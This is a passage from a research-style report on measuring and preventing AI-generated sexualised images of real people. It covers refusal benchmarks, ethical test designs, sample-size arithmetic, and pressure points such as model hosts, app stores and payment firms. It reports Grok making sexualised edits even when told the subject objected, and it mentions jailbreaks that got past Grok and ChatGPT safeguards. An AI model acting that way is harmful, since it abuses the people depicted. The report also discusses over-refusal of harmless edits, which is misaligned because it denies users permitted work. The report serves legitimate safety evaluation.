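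The table doesn't give a failure rate for requests for sexualised images of real people. The unsafe-shown rates for "Other" were 1.64% for Sunburst, 1.53% for Flare and 2.08% for Images 2.0. These rates fit 15, 14 and 19 failures in about 914 requests, which would make "Other" nearly five times as large as the sexual category. If 100 of those requests sought sexualised images of real people, they could account for all of Sunburst's 15 failures or none, so its failure rate on them could be anything from 0% to 15%.

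Results for the sexual category are also a poor substitute for a test on sexualised images of real people. A system could do well on nudes of invented people and badly on edits of real people, because clothing edits can be harder to recognise than nudes. It could also do the opposite, because a developer can apply extra checks whenever a real person appears.

OpenAI did that for its video generator Sora 2 and reported the results separately. For the September 2025 system card, OpenAI collected thousands of requests from red teamers, people who look for weaknesses in a system. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to fulfil every request, to produce plenty of unsafe material for testing the safeguards. It then graded the results and measured what share of the unsafe content the safeguards caught and what share of the harmless content they let through.

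| Adult nudity and sexual content in Sora 2 | Unsafe content missed | Harmless content wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Using someone's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Not using anyone's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |

The safeguards did better on both measures when someone's likeness was involved. This is a little surprising, because a stricter check normally catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless content. The extra checks for real people may have worked well, or the requests involving a likeness may have been easier to judge. OpenAI gives no sample sizes for the rows, so it is unclear how much of the difference could be chance.

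Sora's 1.6% is a share of unsafe content only, while Sunburst's 0.52% is a share of all test requests, including those that led to a safe picture. The two figures therefore do not show that Sunburst, the newer system, is three times as safe. Excluding the requests that led to a safe picture, Sunburst failed on about 1 of 173, or 0.6%. This figure is still not directly comparable with Sora's, because it comes from different requests, a different medium and a sexual category that mixes real and invented people.

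OpenAI also doesn't specify whose likenesses the red teamers used for Sora's likeness row, or whether those people consented. Because Sora had an opt-in rule at launch, the row may be weak evidence of what happens when a stranger uploads someone's photograph to an image generator.

### What a useful row would report

The Sora 2 card shows that a developer can score sexual content involving real people separately. For an image generator, the most useful test of this kind would cover edits to uploaded photographs of adults. It would report results for named public figures separately, because a check on the words of a request can recognise a famous name but not a colleague's face. The developer would publish the number of requests and failures alongside the percentages, so that readers could calculate the uncertainty without having to infer the counts from rounded figures. The test would also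 need more than 193 requests, because reliably telling a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes several thousand.

Results by type of edit also matter, because an average can hide a serious weakness. In a test with 900 requests for nudity and 100 for swimwear, a system that blocked all of the nudity but only half of the swimwear would have an overall failure rate of 5%, even though its failure rate for swimwear was 50%. The categories that Fontana and colleagues used for Grok, such as more revealing clothes, transparent fabric and changed poses, would be a reasonable starting point. The developer should also state which of these edits its policy forbids, so that readers don't mistake a low failure rate under a permissive policy for good enforcement.

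To measure over-refusal, a developer could pair each abusive request with a harmless edit of the same photograph, such as removing a litter bin from the background of a beach picture. The policy has to allow the harmless edit no matter who requests it, which rules out examples like a woman's swimsuit edit of her own photograph. The developer could also report how often at least one of ten attempts at an abusive request succeeds, and how often a series of small edits produces a picture that the system would have refused to make in one step.

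To cover what a laboratory test leaves out, a company could publish figures from real use, such as how many attempts its checks block each month, how many failures it later confirms and how many complaints it receives from people who appear in the pictures. These figures would miss failures that nobody notices, but a sudden rise in complaints would be a warning that the test had missed something. OpenAI already plans its reporting in a similar way for a narrower tool, its CSAM image classifier. The classifier's model card, published on 16 November, has separate sections on offline evaluation, online evaluation, performance across demographic groups and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026).

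The main objection to such detail is that it could help abusers. They could learn what to ask for from a table showing that a system stops nudity but often allows transparent clothing. That risk is a fair reason to fix a serious weakness before publishing it, or to share the finest breakdown only with auditors. An overall rate for real people gives an abuser no instructions, so there is less reason to withhold it. Users also find weaknesses quickly without system cards, as they did with Grok.

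Readers could rank Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI by such a row only if all four published one using the same requests and the same grader. Otherwise, a company that wrote easier requests would look safer. WIRED's June test of several chatbots came closer to a fair comparison, but a journalist's test is too small to estimate a failure rate. A company's own results would still be useful if it were under investigation. X and xAI, for example, could have used a table of failures on edits of real people's photographs, with the number of requests beside it, to show the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada whether their safeguards worked.

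## How can outsiders test refusals without making abusive images?

Academics, journalists and regulators also test image generators, usually with the same access as an ordinary customer. They can't see a company's logs or internal checks, but they can choose their own requests and definition of failure. Academics mostly use public benchmarks, fixed sets of requests that anyone can send to any system.

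### How a benchmark produces a score

A tester sends the requests, counts the refusals and runs an automatic classifier on the pictures that come back. If a system refuses 60 of 100 abusive requests and returns 40 pictures, 20 of which the classifier flags as unsafe, the refusal rate is 60%. The unsafe rate is 20% of requests or 50% of pictures, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports.

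The number of attempts matters too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, made two pictures per request and counted the request as a failure if the classifier flagged either. If each picture independently has a chance *p* of breaking the rules, the request fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)².

Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open-weight model, failed on 97.6% of the test's requests for explicit pornography. By that formula, about 85% of its individual pictures broke the rules.

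A model can also score low because it is incompetent. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, switched off the external safeguards on seven models and made ten pictures for each of 1,184 unsafe requests. The two diffusion models looked safer than the five newer models, which combine language and image generation. But when the researchers checked the pictures for 50 complicated requests, one diffusion model's were garbled 80% of the time, and the safety classifier had labelled 99.4% of the garbled pictures as safe. Harmless versions of the same requests came out garbled almost as often, so the cause was poor comprehension rather than a safeguard. When the researchers translated one set of requests into Chinese, both diffusion models scored zero because they couldn't follow the instructions.

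Classifier errors set another limit. Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 91.8% for theirs, which is good by the standards of the field. If it makes mistakes equally often in both directions, and the true unsafe rate is *u*, the measured rate will be

0.918 × *u* + 0.082 × (1 − *u*).

A system that fails 1% of the time would appear to fail about 9% of the time, and most of the flags would be false alarms. Such a classifier can distinguish a system that fails on 20% of requests from one that fails on 60%, but it can't check a claim like OpenAI's that fewer than 1% of sexual requests get through, unless people look at the flagged pictures.

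### What the public benchmarks cover

Zhang and colleagues collected 6,432 text requests in 14 categories, none using an uploaded photograph, and tried them on eight open-weight models. Two of the categories cover explicit and borderline pornography. Another covers political figures, where any picture of a recognisable politician counts as a failure, although OpenAI's rules often allow such pictures. The researchers discarded requests that didn't produce the intended content in two models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and then included both models in the test. The failure scores are therefore higher than a random sample of abusive requests would give, especially for those two models. Because the models ran without an operator, the scores mostly measure what they can draw rather than what they refuse.

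*FVH-BENCH* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October, tested 11 generators with 669 written requests. The generators included OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and four of Google's Nano Banana models. On average they refused 2.45% of the requests, and GPT Image 2, the most cautious, refused only 5.38%. These alarming figures mostly concern requests that aren't sexual. The benchmark tests for pictures that help someone do harm, such as forged records or illustrated instructions for something dangerous, and sexual content and exploitation is one of its ten domains. Generators probably refuse plain requests for nudity far more often, since OpenAI's checks blocked about 89% of the sexual requests in the company's own September test.

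In January, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison of two image generators. On standard requests, Google's Nano Banana Pro had a safety score of 60.00% and Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 47.94%. Their scores were 54.00% and 19.67% on requests designed to defeat safeguards, and 65.59% and 57.53% on a test of regulatory compliance. These scores combine every kind of risk the study covers, so they don't show how either system handles sexual content. Both systems were also tested only with written requests.

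Nano Banana Pro gave safe answers 60% of the time in one study and refused 2.54% of requests in the other. The results are compatible because the studies used different requests and a system can give a safe answer without refusing. But each number alone would give a very different impression of the product.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to the problem of edited photographs. Its 6,802 scenarios cover seven tasks, including edits to a supplied picture and series of edits over several turns. In the editing scenarios, the picture and the instruction each look harmless and only the combination breaks the rules, as in most requests to undress someone. Three AI models judged the results, and on a subset their average scores correlated closely (0.96) with those of three human raters. GPT-5 produced harmful content in 29.0% of the editing scenarios and Gemini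 2.5 in 51.6%. These rates cover all types of harmful content, and Lee and colleagues found the models relatively robust on sexual content.

| | Sexual content | Real people | Edits to a supplied picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Political figures, as a separate category | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | One of ten domains | No separate category | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Not separated in the overall scores | Not separated in the overall scores | No |
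| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Not separated in the main results | Yes, in one step or several |

None of the four gives a failure rate for sexual edits to photographs of real people. Commercial testers don't give one either, but according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), researchers at the firm Mindgard found that safeguards on ChatGPT and Grok could still let sexual and violent images through.

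The omission makes sense, because a benchmark of this kind built on strangers' photographs would harm one of those strangers every time a safeguard failed. A tester who sent a thousand requests to a system that fails 5% of the time would create about 50 abusive images. If the photographs showed minors, the test could be a crime.

### Testing with a harmless stand-in

A proxy test avoids making abusive images by replacing the harmful content with something innocent. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used one in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* to examine a recommended safeguard. Child-safety organisations advise developers to remove pictures of children from training data that also contains adult sexual content. Removing known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) isn't enough, because a model trained on pictures of children and on pornography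 may be able to combine the two and produce CSAM, even if its training data contained none. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the organisations' recommendations.

Creţu and colleagues couldn't ask a model for CSAM, so they asked for images of a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for the sexual content. The model has to combine the glasses with a child, and glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

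The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures, using the picture, the caption or both. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child, but it also flagged 35.0% of those that didn't. They used it to filter two public datasets, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures, and it removed about 27% of each. They estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller dataset and about 519,000 in the larger.

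They then trained image models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions, keeping the training method, starting weights and data order the same so that any difference would come from the filter. People recruited online rated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that a generated picture showed a child wearing glasses. A rating of at least "slightly confident" counted as a success for the person trying to misuse the model.

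Creţu and colleagues asked how many independent requests, *n*, someone would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. That chance is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the share of requests that succeed. With the filtered models, a user needed 12 requests on the smaller dataset and 9 on the larger. An automated search for better wording reduced these to 9 and 7. Twelve requests correspond to a success rate of roughly 23%, so the filter hardly slows down someone willing to spend a few minutes. For a user to need 10,000 requests, the success rate would have to be about 0.03%.

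The filter did clearly make the children in the pictures look older. Raters judged them to be about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. It also had side effects, such as making mothers look older. For open-weight models, further training undid nearly all of the protection.

To test whether a better filter would have worked, the researchers also simulated a perfect one. They used a model that couldn't have seen the cartoon character Sprigatito, because the model had finished training before the character first appeared in November 2022. No written request produced the character. After a little further training on pictures of Sprigatito, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

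The finding that filtered models can still draw children doesn't depend on using glasses as a stand-in for sexual content, since the raters were looking at images of children. Creţu and colleagues say they can't confirm the hypothesis that their results for glasses carry over to CSAM. Sexual content involves bodies and poses, which may be harder for a model to combine with a child than glasses on a face. Their models were also much smaller than commercial ones, so the results are probably too reassuring, if anything.

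A more basic limit of proxies is that they test what a model can draw. A hosted system has no reason to refuse a request for a child wearing glasses, so that request can't test its refusals. A developer could instead train a copy of its safeguards to enforce a harmless rule, such as a ban on adding hats to photographs of real people, and invite outsiders to break it. This would test the design of the safeguards, including how they handle repeated attempts, without anyone making a sexual image. But it wouldn't show how well the deployed version recognises a sexual edit.

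### Photographs of people who have agreed

Testers can measure real refusals by using photographs of people who agree to take part. A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so a generator has to treat a volunteer's picture the same way as a stranger's.

In January 2026, nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and made up stories in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who hadn't agreed. Reuters reported the test in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* has the fullest figures.

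| | Requests | Sexualised pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower rate in the second batch came from changes to the model, changes to the policy or chance. Chance could plausibly explain it, because a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. That calculation also assumes the requests were independent, which they weren't, since the same few reporters wrote them all. The test is much stronger evidence that Grok failed often than that it was improving.

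ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests every time. Their difference from Grok is less decisive than it looks, because the reporters made the test easy by saying that the person objected, which a real abuser has no reason to do. The Guardian found in the same month that ChatGPT and Gemini would put a woman into a bikini, so some of the refusals Reuters saw may have been reactions to the reporters' story rather than to the edit. The easy wording makes Grok's result more damning, because a system that makes the edit after being told that someone objects is unlikely to refuse when the request doesn't mention an objection.

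The reporters didn't ask for nudity or sex acts, so their figures don't show how Grok would have handled those requests. They also didn't report sending harmless edit requests for comparison. Without those, a chatbot that refused to edit any photograph of a person would get a perfect score.

### Photographs of people who don't exist

Consent doesn't remove all the risk to a volunteer. The company running the generator may keep the pictures, someone may leak them, and the volunteer may later change their mind. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) argue in *BODYBENCH* that digitally undressing someone in a photograph can harm that person even with informed consent, and they used only invented people.

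BodyBench tests whether invisible changes to a photograph can stop an editing model from undressing the person in it. It uses 648 generated pictures of clothed adults, three for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four backgrounds. Although BodyBench doesn't test refusals, its scoring would suit a refusal test too. An edit counts as a full success for the abuser only if the result is sexualised, looks natural and is still recognisable as the same person. Software scores each property separately, using nudity detection and the amount of exposed skin for sexualisation, a model of people's preferences among pictures for naturalness, and face recognition for identity.

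These scores also need a baseline from unprotected photographs. In one setting, Qiwei and colleagues found that photographs with no protection scored 0.49 out of 1 for preventing sexualisation, because the old open-weight editing model they used doesn't reliably produce a nude even from an unprotected photograph. Without the baseline, a tester would credit the protection with the model's own failures. Garbled pictures cause the same mistake in other benchmarks.

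The main difficulty with testing refusals on invented people is that a hosted system may treat them differently from real ones. xAI allows nude pictures of imaginary adults, so if Grok undressed one of these 648 people, that might be within the rules. A generated photograph can also carry a watermark that identifies it as synthetic, and a system that checks for one could reasonably apply looser limits. Results on invented faces could therefore overstate how often a system would undress a real person. They could also understate it, if slightly odd faces make the system more likely to refuse.

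### Scoring the decision, and sampling what is public

A tester can sometimes get a result without producing a picture, because a refusal is itself a result. Lee and colleagues recorded whether each refusal came from the model, as a written reply, or from the surrounding system, as an error or an empty response. For pictures, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 refused only with errors or empty responses, so an outsider could see that a request had failed but not why.

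If Reuters had counted only written refusals, it would have badly underestimated how often Grok didn't deliver the sexualised picture. This happened in 24 of the 98 requests, but Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases. At other times it didn't reply, gave a generic error or drew somebody else. Counting every returned picture as a failure would overestimate failures, because a system may answer a request for underwear with a picture of a raincoat. A person or program therefore has to examine the returned pictures. A classifier running on the tester's own computer can do most of this and delete each file afterwards, though under the broad definition of NCII an abusive picture has still existed for a moment.

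Only the developer can prevent a failed refusal from producing an abusive image during a test. It could give approved testers a version of its system that checks the photograph and the request, reports whether it would generate the image, and then stops. This would make very large tests safe, even for nudity. But the tests would overstate the failure rate, because they would leave out the check that normally blocks some finished pictures. Testers would also have to trust that their version matched the public one.

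Outsiders can also sample pictures that are already public, which creates no new abuse. Fontana and colleagues did this with Grok's replies on X, with approval from their university's ethics board. They removed usernames before storing anything, analysed the data with open models on their own machines so that no outside company received it, and published neither pictures nor detailed requests. They acknowledge that their collection method probably broke X's rules, but argue that the public interest outweighed the limited harm. Sampling public pictures works only where a generator posts in public, and it misses outright refusals.

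### Consent and care in research

The people in Fontana and colleagues' sample hadn't agreed to be studied. Some researchers think the field has been far too relaxed about consent. In their position paper on deepfake research, Qiwei and colleagues reject the assumption that a picture is fair to use because it is public, and say that putting nude or sexualised bodies into a dataset without consent crosses an ethical red line. They cite a 2025 paper by Cintaqia and colleagues, *Stop the nonconsensual use of nude images in research*.

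The objection is a problem for anyone who tests safeguards, because a nudity classifier has to learn from pictures of nudity. A benchmark that uses such a classifier to protect its human reviewers may depend on photographs used without the consent of the people in them. Even if better classifiers protect more people than the dataset harms, people who sell sexual pictures of themselves, like those Redmiles interviewed, would bear the harm without having been given a choice. Researchers could instead pay adults for pictures made for this purpose. Such a dataset would be smaller and more expensive, and it would need careful recruiting to cover different bodies and skin tones, but it would still be possible.

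Even a proxy test can use real people's photographs without their permission. To test whether filtering would stop someone from training a model on one particular child, Creţu and colleagues used a few public photographs of three child actors, again with glasses as the stand-in. Members of their own team rated the results, and they published no names or pictures and said they would delete the models. They later questioned their decision to treat photographs on the children's social media as fair to use. They wrote that perhaps they should have bought posed stock photographs, and that ideally they would have asked the children and their parents.

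The people who look at the pictures need protection as well. Qiwei and colleagues warn of secondary traumatic stress, which is distress from repeated exposure to other people's abuse, and say that this research isn't suitable for everyone. Protecting reviewers can conflict with good measurement, because having two people rate every picture independently shows how often they disagree but doubles the exposure. A compromise is to have one person rate everything and a second rate a random tenth, with the pictures blurred wherever the detail doesn't matter. Before generating any pictures, Creţu and colleagues used statistical simulations to work out how few they needed, which is worth doing even when the pictures are harmless.

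Researchers can also do useful work without handling abusive images. Ding and colleagues mapped the tools behind this abuse from research papers, news reports and technical documents, and tried to cite those sources instead of linking to the tools, to avoid sending people there. This approach can't measure a refusal rate, though. For projects that do involve abusive images, Qiwei and colleagues want experts on sexual violence involved from the initial design, when they can still change the plan.

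### A test that outsiders could run

Researchers could combine most of these methods to check, for example, a company's claim that its generator lets through fewer than 1% of sexual edits to photographs of real adults.

Researchers would start by recruiting perhaps 60 adult volunteers of different ages, body types and skin tones. The volunteers shouldn't be the researchers' own students or employees, who might find it hard to say no. Each would supply new, clothed photographs that have never been online, and sign a form listing the kinds of edit the researchers will request. They could withdraw at any time and keep their fee. The researchers would ask the system to edit these photographs to show swimwear, underwear, transparent fabric and sexualised poses, but would request nudity only for images of invented adults. They would also request the milder edits for the invented adults. If the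 system refuses those about as often for invented people as for the volunteers, that would be some evidence that its nudity results apply to real people too.

Testers should write each request in three versions: one with no mention of consent, one with a claim that the person has agreed and one with a statement that the person hasn't. Comparing the results would show how much the system's response depends on the requested edit and how much on the information about consent, which Reuters' test couldn't separate.

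The harmless edit paired with each prohibited one should be as similar to it as possible. If one request replaces a woman's dress with underwear, its partner could replace the same dress in the same photograph with a raincoat. The useful measure is the gap between the two refusal rates. A system that refuses everything or nothing has a gap of zero, while one that refuses 99% of the prohibited edits and 4% of the harmless ones has a gap of 95 percentage points. The harmless edits also show whether the system can change someone's clothes at all, so that researchers don't mistake a failure to make the edit for a refusal.

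Some tests should reach the prohibited result through a series of small edits, and others should request the same result in a single step for comparison. The evidence that a series is more dangerous is weak. In Lee and colleagues' results, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 each failed 2.3 percentage points more often when the edits came in a series than when there was only one, a gap that chance could easily produce with 781 scenarios for each task. But those scenarios covered every kind of harm, and clothing may be different because it can be removed gradually. Researchers should count each series as one trial, compare its last picture with the original photograph, and include some series of harmless edits, since a system could also become overcautious as a conversation gets longer.

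The number of trials follows from the formula in the glasses study. If the true failure rate were *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When that chance falls below 5%, the researchers can fairly say that the rate is lower than *r*. Allowing for a failure or two takes more trials:

| Claim to support | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 trials | 93 trials | 124 trials |
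| Below 1% | 299 trials | 473 trials | 628 trials |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 trials | 4,742 trials | 6,294 trials |

(The 3,700 trials given earlier for a rate below 0.1% came from a stricter standard of 2.5%.)

The table assumes that the trials are independent, which they won't be if a system sexualises some people's photographs more readily than others'. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per volunteer and ρ is the correlation between results for the same volunteer. If ρ is 0.05, 628 trials spread over 60 volunteers give as much information as about 426 independent trials. Spread over ten volunteers, they give only as much as about 150. Recruiting more volunteers therefore helps more than sending more requests about the same ones, and it also means fewer attempts per volunteer.

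The researchers should send the prohibited requests one at a time and check each result before sending the next. With 628 trials planned, two failures would still support a claim of "below 1%" but three would not, so they can stop at the third failure without changing the verdict. This limits the total to three sexualised pictures across all the volunteers, however bad the system is. The number of requests sent before stopping also gives some idea of the failure rate. If the third failure comes within the first ten requests, the true rate is very probably above 8%.

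## What can be done when no operator is there to refuse?

The safeguards described so far depend on a company that runs the image generator and wants it to refuse. No such company controls an open-weight model that someone runs at home, and the owner of a nudification website earns money from the pictures that other operators block. In these cases, prevention has to start before the developer releases the model, or involve the businesses that people use to find, download and pay for these tools.

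### Why refusals don't bind these users

Most of the safeguards are separate software around the image model, and a user who runs the model on a home computer controls that software too. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a classifier meant to block sexual pictures. In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who downloaded the model could switch the classifier off. A licence that forbids NCII offers no stronger protection, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies. Only changes to the model's own parameters are part of the model people download, and further training can alter those too.

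Open-weight models account for much of the abusive material on at least one large forum. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people posted on an anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026. A commercial detector that estimates which model made a picture attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, Alibaba's family of open-weight video models. These figures exclude photographs in which only the clothing had changed, because the detector is unreliable when most of a picture is authentic.

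The owner of a nudification website does have servers and could check every request. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, the full study of the twenty websites, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) went through each site as a new customer would and recorded every step from the front page to deleting an account. They uploaded no photographs, so the study covers what the sites advertise and not the quality of what they produce. Ten sites stated in their terms that the user needed the consent of the person pictured, and seven of those also mentioned it before the user generated anything, but such a rule mostly protects the owner if nobody checks for consent. Nine sites offered to show the person in a sexual act, and five sold access to their generator so that customers could build their own services. Some paid commissions of up to 50% for bringing in new users.

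The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found 181 websites in March 2026 that would sexualise an uploaded photograph (*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, 2026). The sites had about 40 million unique visitors a month in total, though that figure probably double-counts people who used several sites. The list also includes general photo editors with no working safeguards, so the rise from 20 sites to 181 doesn't measure how fast the trade has grown.

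In their map of this abuse, Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind it into eleven types with five roles:

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, generative models, and the apps and websites that run them |
| Distribution | Public platforms and private channels |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores |
| Infrastructure | Sites for sharing code and models; cloud, domain-name and sign-in services |
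| Payment | Card companies, other payment processors and cryptocurrency |

The map is useful here because it shows who else could act when the person making the picture won't. It doesn't measure how much each technology contributes.

### Do developers' choices predict misuse?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that the most important choices come early. They say that a few open-weight models dominate the making of sexual AI videos, and that known techniques could make those models harder to misuse. They conclude that a developer contributes foreseeably to avoidable harm if it trains a realistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual material, adds no lasting safeguards and then publishes the weights.

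To find out which models people use, they selected ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads a month. They searched for each name on six Reddit forums, on Civitai (a site for sharing image and video models) and on an archive of Civitai's content. They then compared each family's share of the sexual results with its share of the other results. On Reddit, Wan accounted for 40% of the sexual results and 16% of the rest, a ratio of about 2.5.

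Kamachee and colleagues name four model families as disproportionately sexual, but only Wan has a ratio above 1 on all three of their counts. LTX-Video, another of the four, scored 2.33 on one count and 0.04 on another. Search results are also an indirect measure of sexual videos of real people, since most sexual AI videos may show invented people. Cui and colleagues' data are more direct because they come from abusive videos of real people, and Wan is far ahead in those data too. The claim that a few models dominate is therefore well supported for video, with Wan accounting for most of that dominance.

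The link to developers' choices is weaker. Alibaba reported, in a single sentence, that it had filtered sexual material from Wan's training data. The developer of Mochi 1, another of the ten models, reported no precautions, yet the model's ratio was 0.05 on both counts that included it. If reported precautions predicted less misuse, Wan would have had the lower ratio. Alibaba's filter may have been poor, or Wan may be better at generating realistic people. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers to ask what precautions they had taken and received one brief reply.

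Their best evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the first on web pictures that included pornography, and filtered adult content out of the data for the second. For the third, SDXL, it didn't say what it had done. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each that users had shared on Civitai, and reported the ratio of sexual variants to others. Dividing the first number by the ratio gives the approximate number of other variants:

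| | Sexual variants | Other variants (inferred) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 75,700 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 930 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 27,600 | 0.69 |

Between the first generation and the second, sexual variants fell by a factor of about 200. Other variants fell by a factor of about 80, so people were avoiding the second generation for almost every purpose. If the filter did not cause that wider avoidance, it cut sexual variants by a further factor of about 2.5. If it did, as some Reddit users said at the time, it caused nearly the whole fall. The true effect could be anywhere between the two. SDXL is weaker evidence than it seems, because the claim that Stability AI went back to training on sexual material rests partly on how people later used the model.

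Safeguards matter as well as the decision to release weights, because a hosted model without effective safeguards can do at least as much damage as an open one until its operator steps in. When Kamachee and colleagues collected their data in November 2025, xAI's hosted video generator accounted for a smaller share of the sexual discussion on Reddit than of the non-sexual discussion. Weeks later, Grok was posting millions of sexualised pictures.

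### Filtering, retraining and slower release

Filtering sexual material out of the training data should force users to train the model on nudity before they can misuse it. In Creţu and colleagues' experiment with pictures of children, further training undid nearly all of a filter's protection. Once one person shares a retrained model, everyone else only has to download it.

Developers can also try to remove an ability after training, which researchers call unlearning. With most methods, a modest amount of retraining brings the ability back. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones. That would stop a hobbyist who trains for an evening, but perhaps not someone prepared to train for longer. A developer can only find out whether the removal lasts by retraining its own model as an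 abuser would, and none of the ten video developers reported having done so.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights only after fixing what it finds. Developers have reason to wait because a release can't be reversed. SDXL came out in July 2023 and was still one of the main tools in Cui and colleagues' sample in early 2026. But if the developer finds no lasting fix, a staged release only postpones the problem, and small companies and academic groups may not be able to afford the hosted phase.

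Withholding weights altogether would hinder research, including studies of this abuse. Fontana and colleagues, for example, relied on open models for privacy. Kamachee and colleagues regard powerful open-weight models as probably inevitable and don't call for a ban on them.

### Rules at the sites that host models

A likeness model is a variant of an image generator trained on photographs of one person. Most are small add-on files that work with a larger model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Making a likeness model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. In a second, hand-labelled sample, 96% of about 2,080 likeness models depicted women.

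Hawkins and colleagues read the models' names, tags and descriptions but generated no pictures, so they can't say how many of these models people used for NCII. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the Civitai models and "nude" on 0.2%. Those figures probably understate how many models were meant for sexual images, since Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. The ban applied to pictures on the site, but it was unclear whether it also applied to models that could make them. Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of every kind, forbade content published without the consent of the people shown, yet it hosted nearly 200 likeness models.

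In spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new regulation, Civitai banned all content based on real people's likenesses. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests, according to reporting by the news site 404 Media, cited by Kamachee and colleagues. If most of the 5,000 came from the collection that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, users moved about 15% of that collection to Hugging Face.

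The other 85% did not necessarily disappear. Nearly all the sexual models that Cui and colleagues found linked on the forum were on a single archive, and 63.0% of the models shared through it had been deleted at least once by their original host. This figure shows that deletion often fails once people have had time to make copies, but it isn't a survival rate, because a model that vanished completely would never have reached the archive.

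Checking models before publication should therefore work better than deleting them afterwards, and Civitai's record on children supports this. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there built to produce photorealistic minors, and the company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI-generated CSAM. A search of names and descriptions could miss a disguised model, but the contrast with the 34,439 celebrity models on the same site suggests that enforcement depended on the company's priorities. Hawkins and colleagues propose that hosts require evidence of consent before accepting any model of a real person, and ban the most prolific uploaders, one of whom had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models.

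Even perfect enforcement would mainly protect famous women. Of the sexual likeness models that Cui and colleagues traced, 98.6% depicted female celebrities, whereas 55.8% of the images and videos on the forum showed people who weren't celebrities. Newer tools can work from one photograph, so a user can make images of a classmate without training a model. Comparing the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research, as Cui and colleagues do, exaggerates the shift towards private individuals that they describe, because one of the main sites in the earlier research allowed only celebrities.

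### App stores, payment firms and service providers

App stores can act quickly against nudification apps. In March 2026 ISD found such apps in both Apple's and Google's stores by searching for common terms. By June the same searches no longer returned them. The apps could still be in the stores under other descriptions, and app stores have no control over nudification websites.

ISD's traffic estimates roughly indicate what other pressure could achieve. The ten most popular sites received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. Just over half came from people who went directly to the address, 25% from search engines, 16.1% from links on other websites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertising. Removing every advertisement and social media link would therefore cut visits by 6.3% at most in the short run. The long-run effect could be larger, because people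 who type in an address have usually visited before and had to discover the site somehow.

Payment firms have less control over these sites than the logos on them suggest. ISD's automated scan found signs of Stripe, Square or PayPal on dozens of the 181 sites but didn't test whether the payments worked. The researchers examined 28 sites closely and found card payments routed through cryptocurrency firms, which makes it harder for a card company to recognise the seller. Financial pressure seems to work better on a business like Civitai, which has other customers to lose, than on one that sells only nudification.

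Hosting companies may have more power. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudification websites, 62 of which used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery. They also report that one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes closed permanently in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew.

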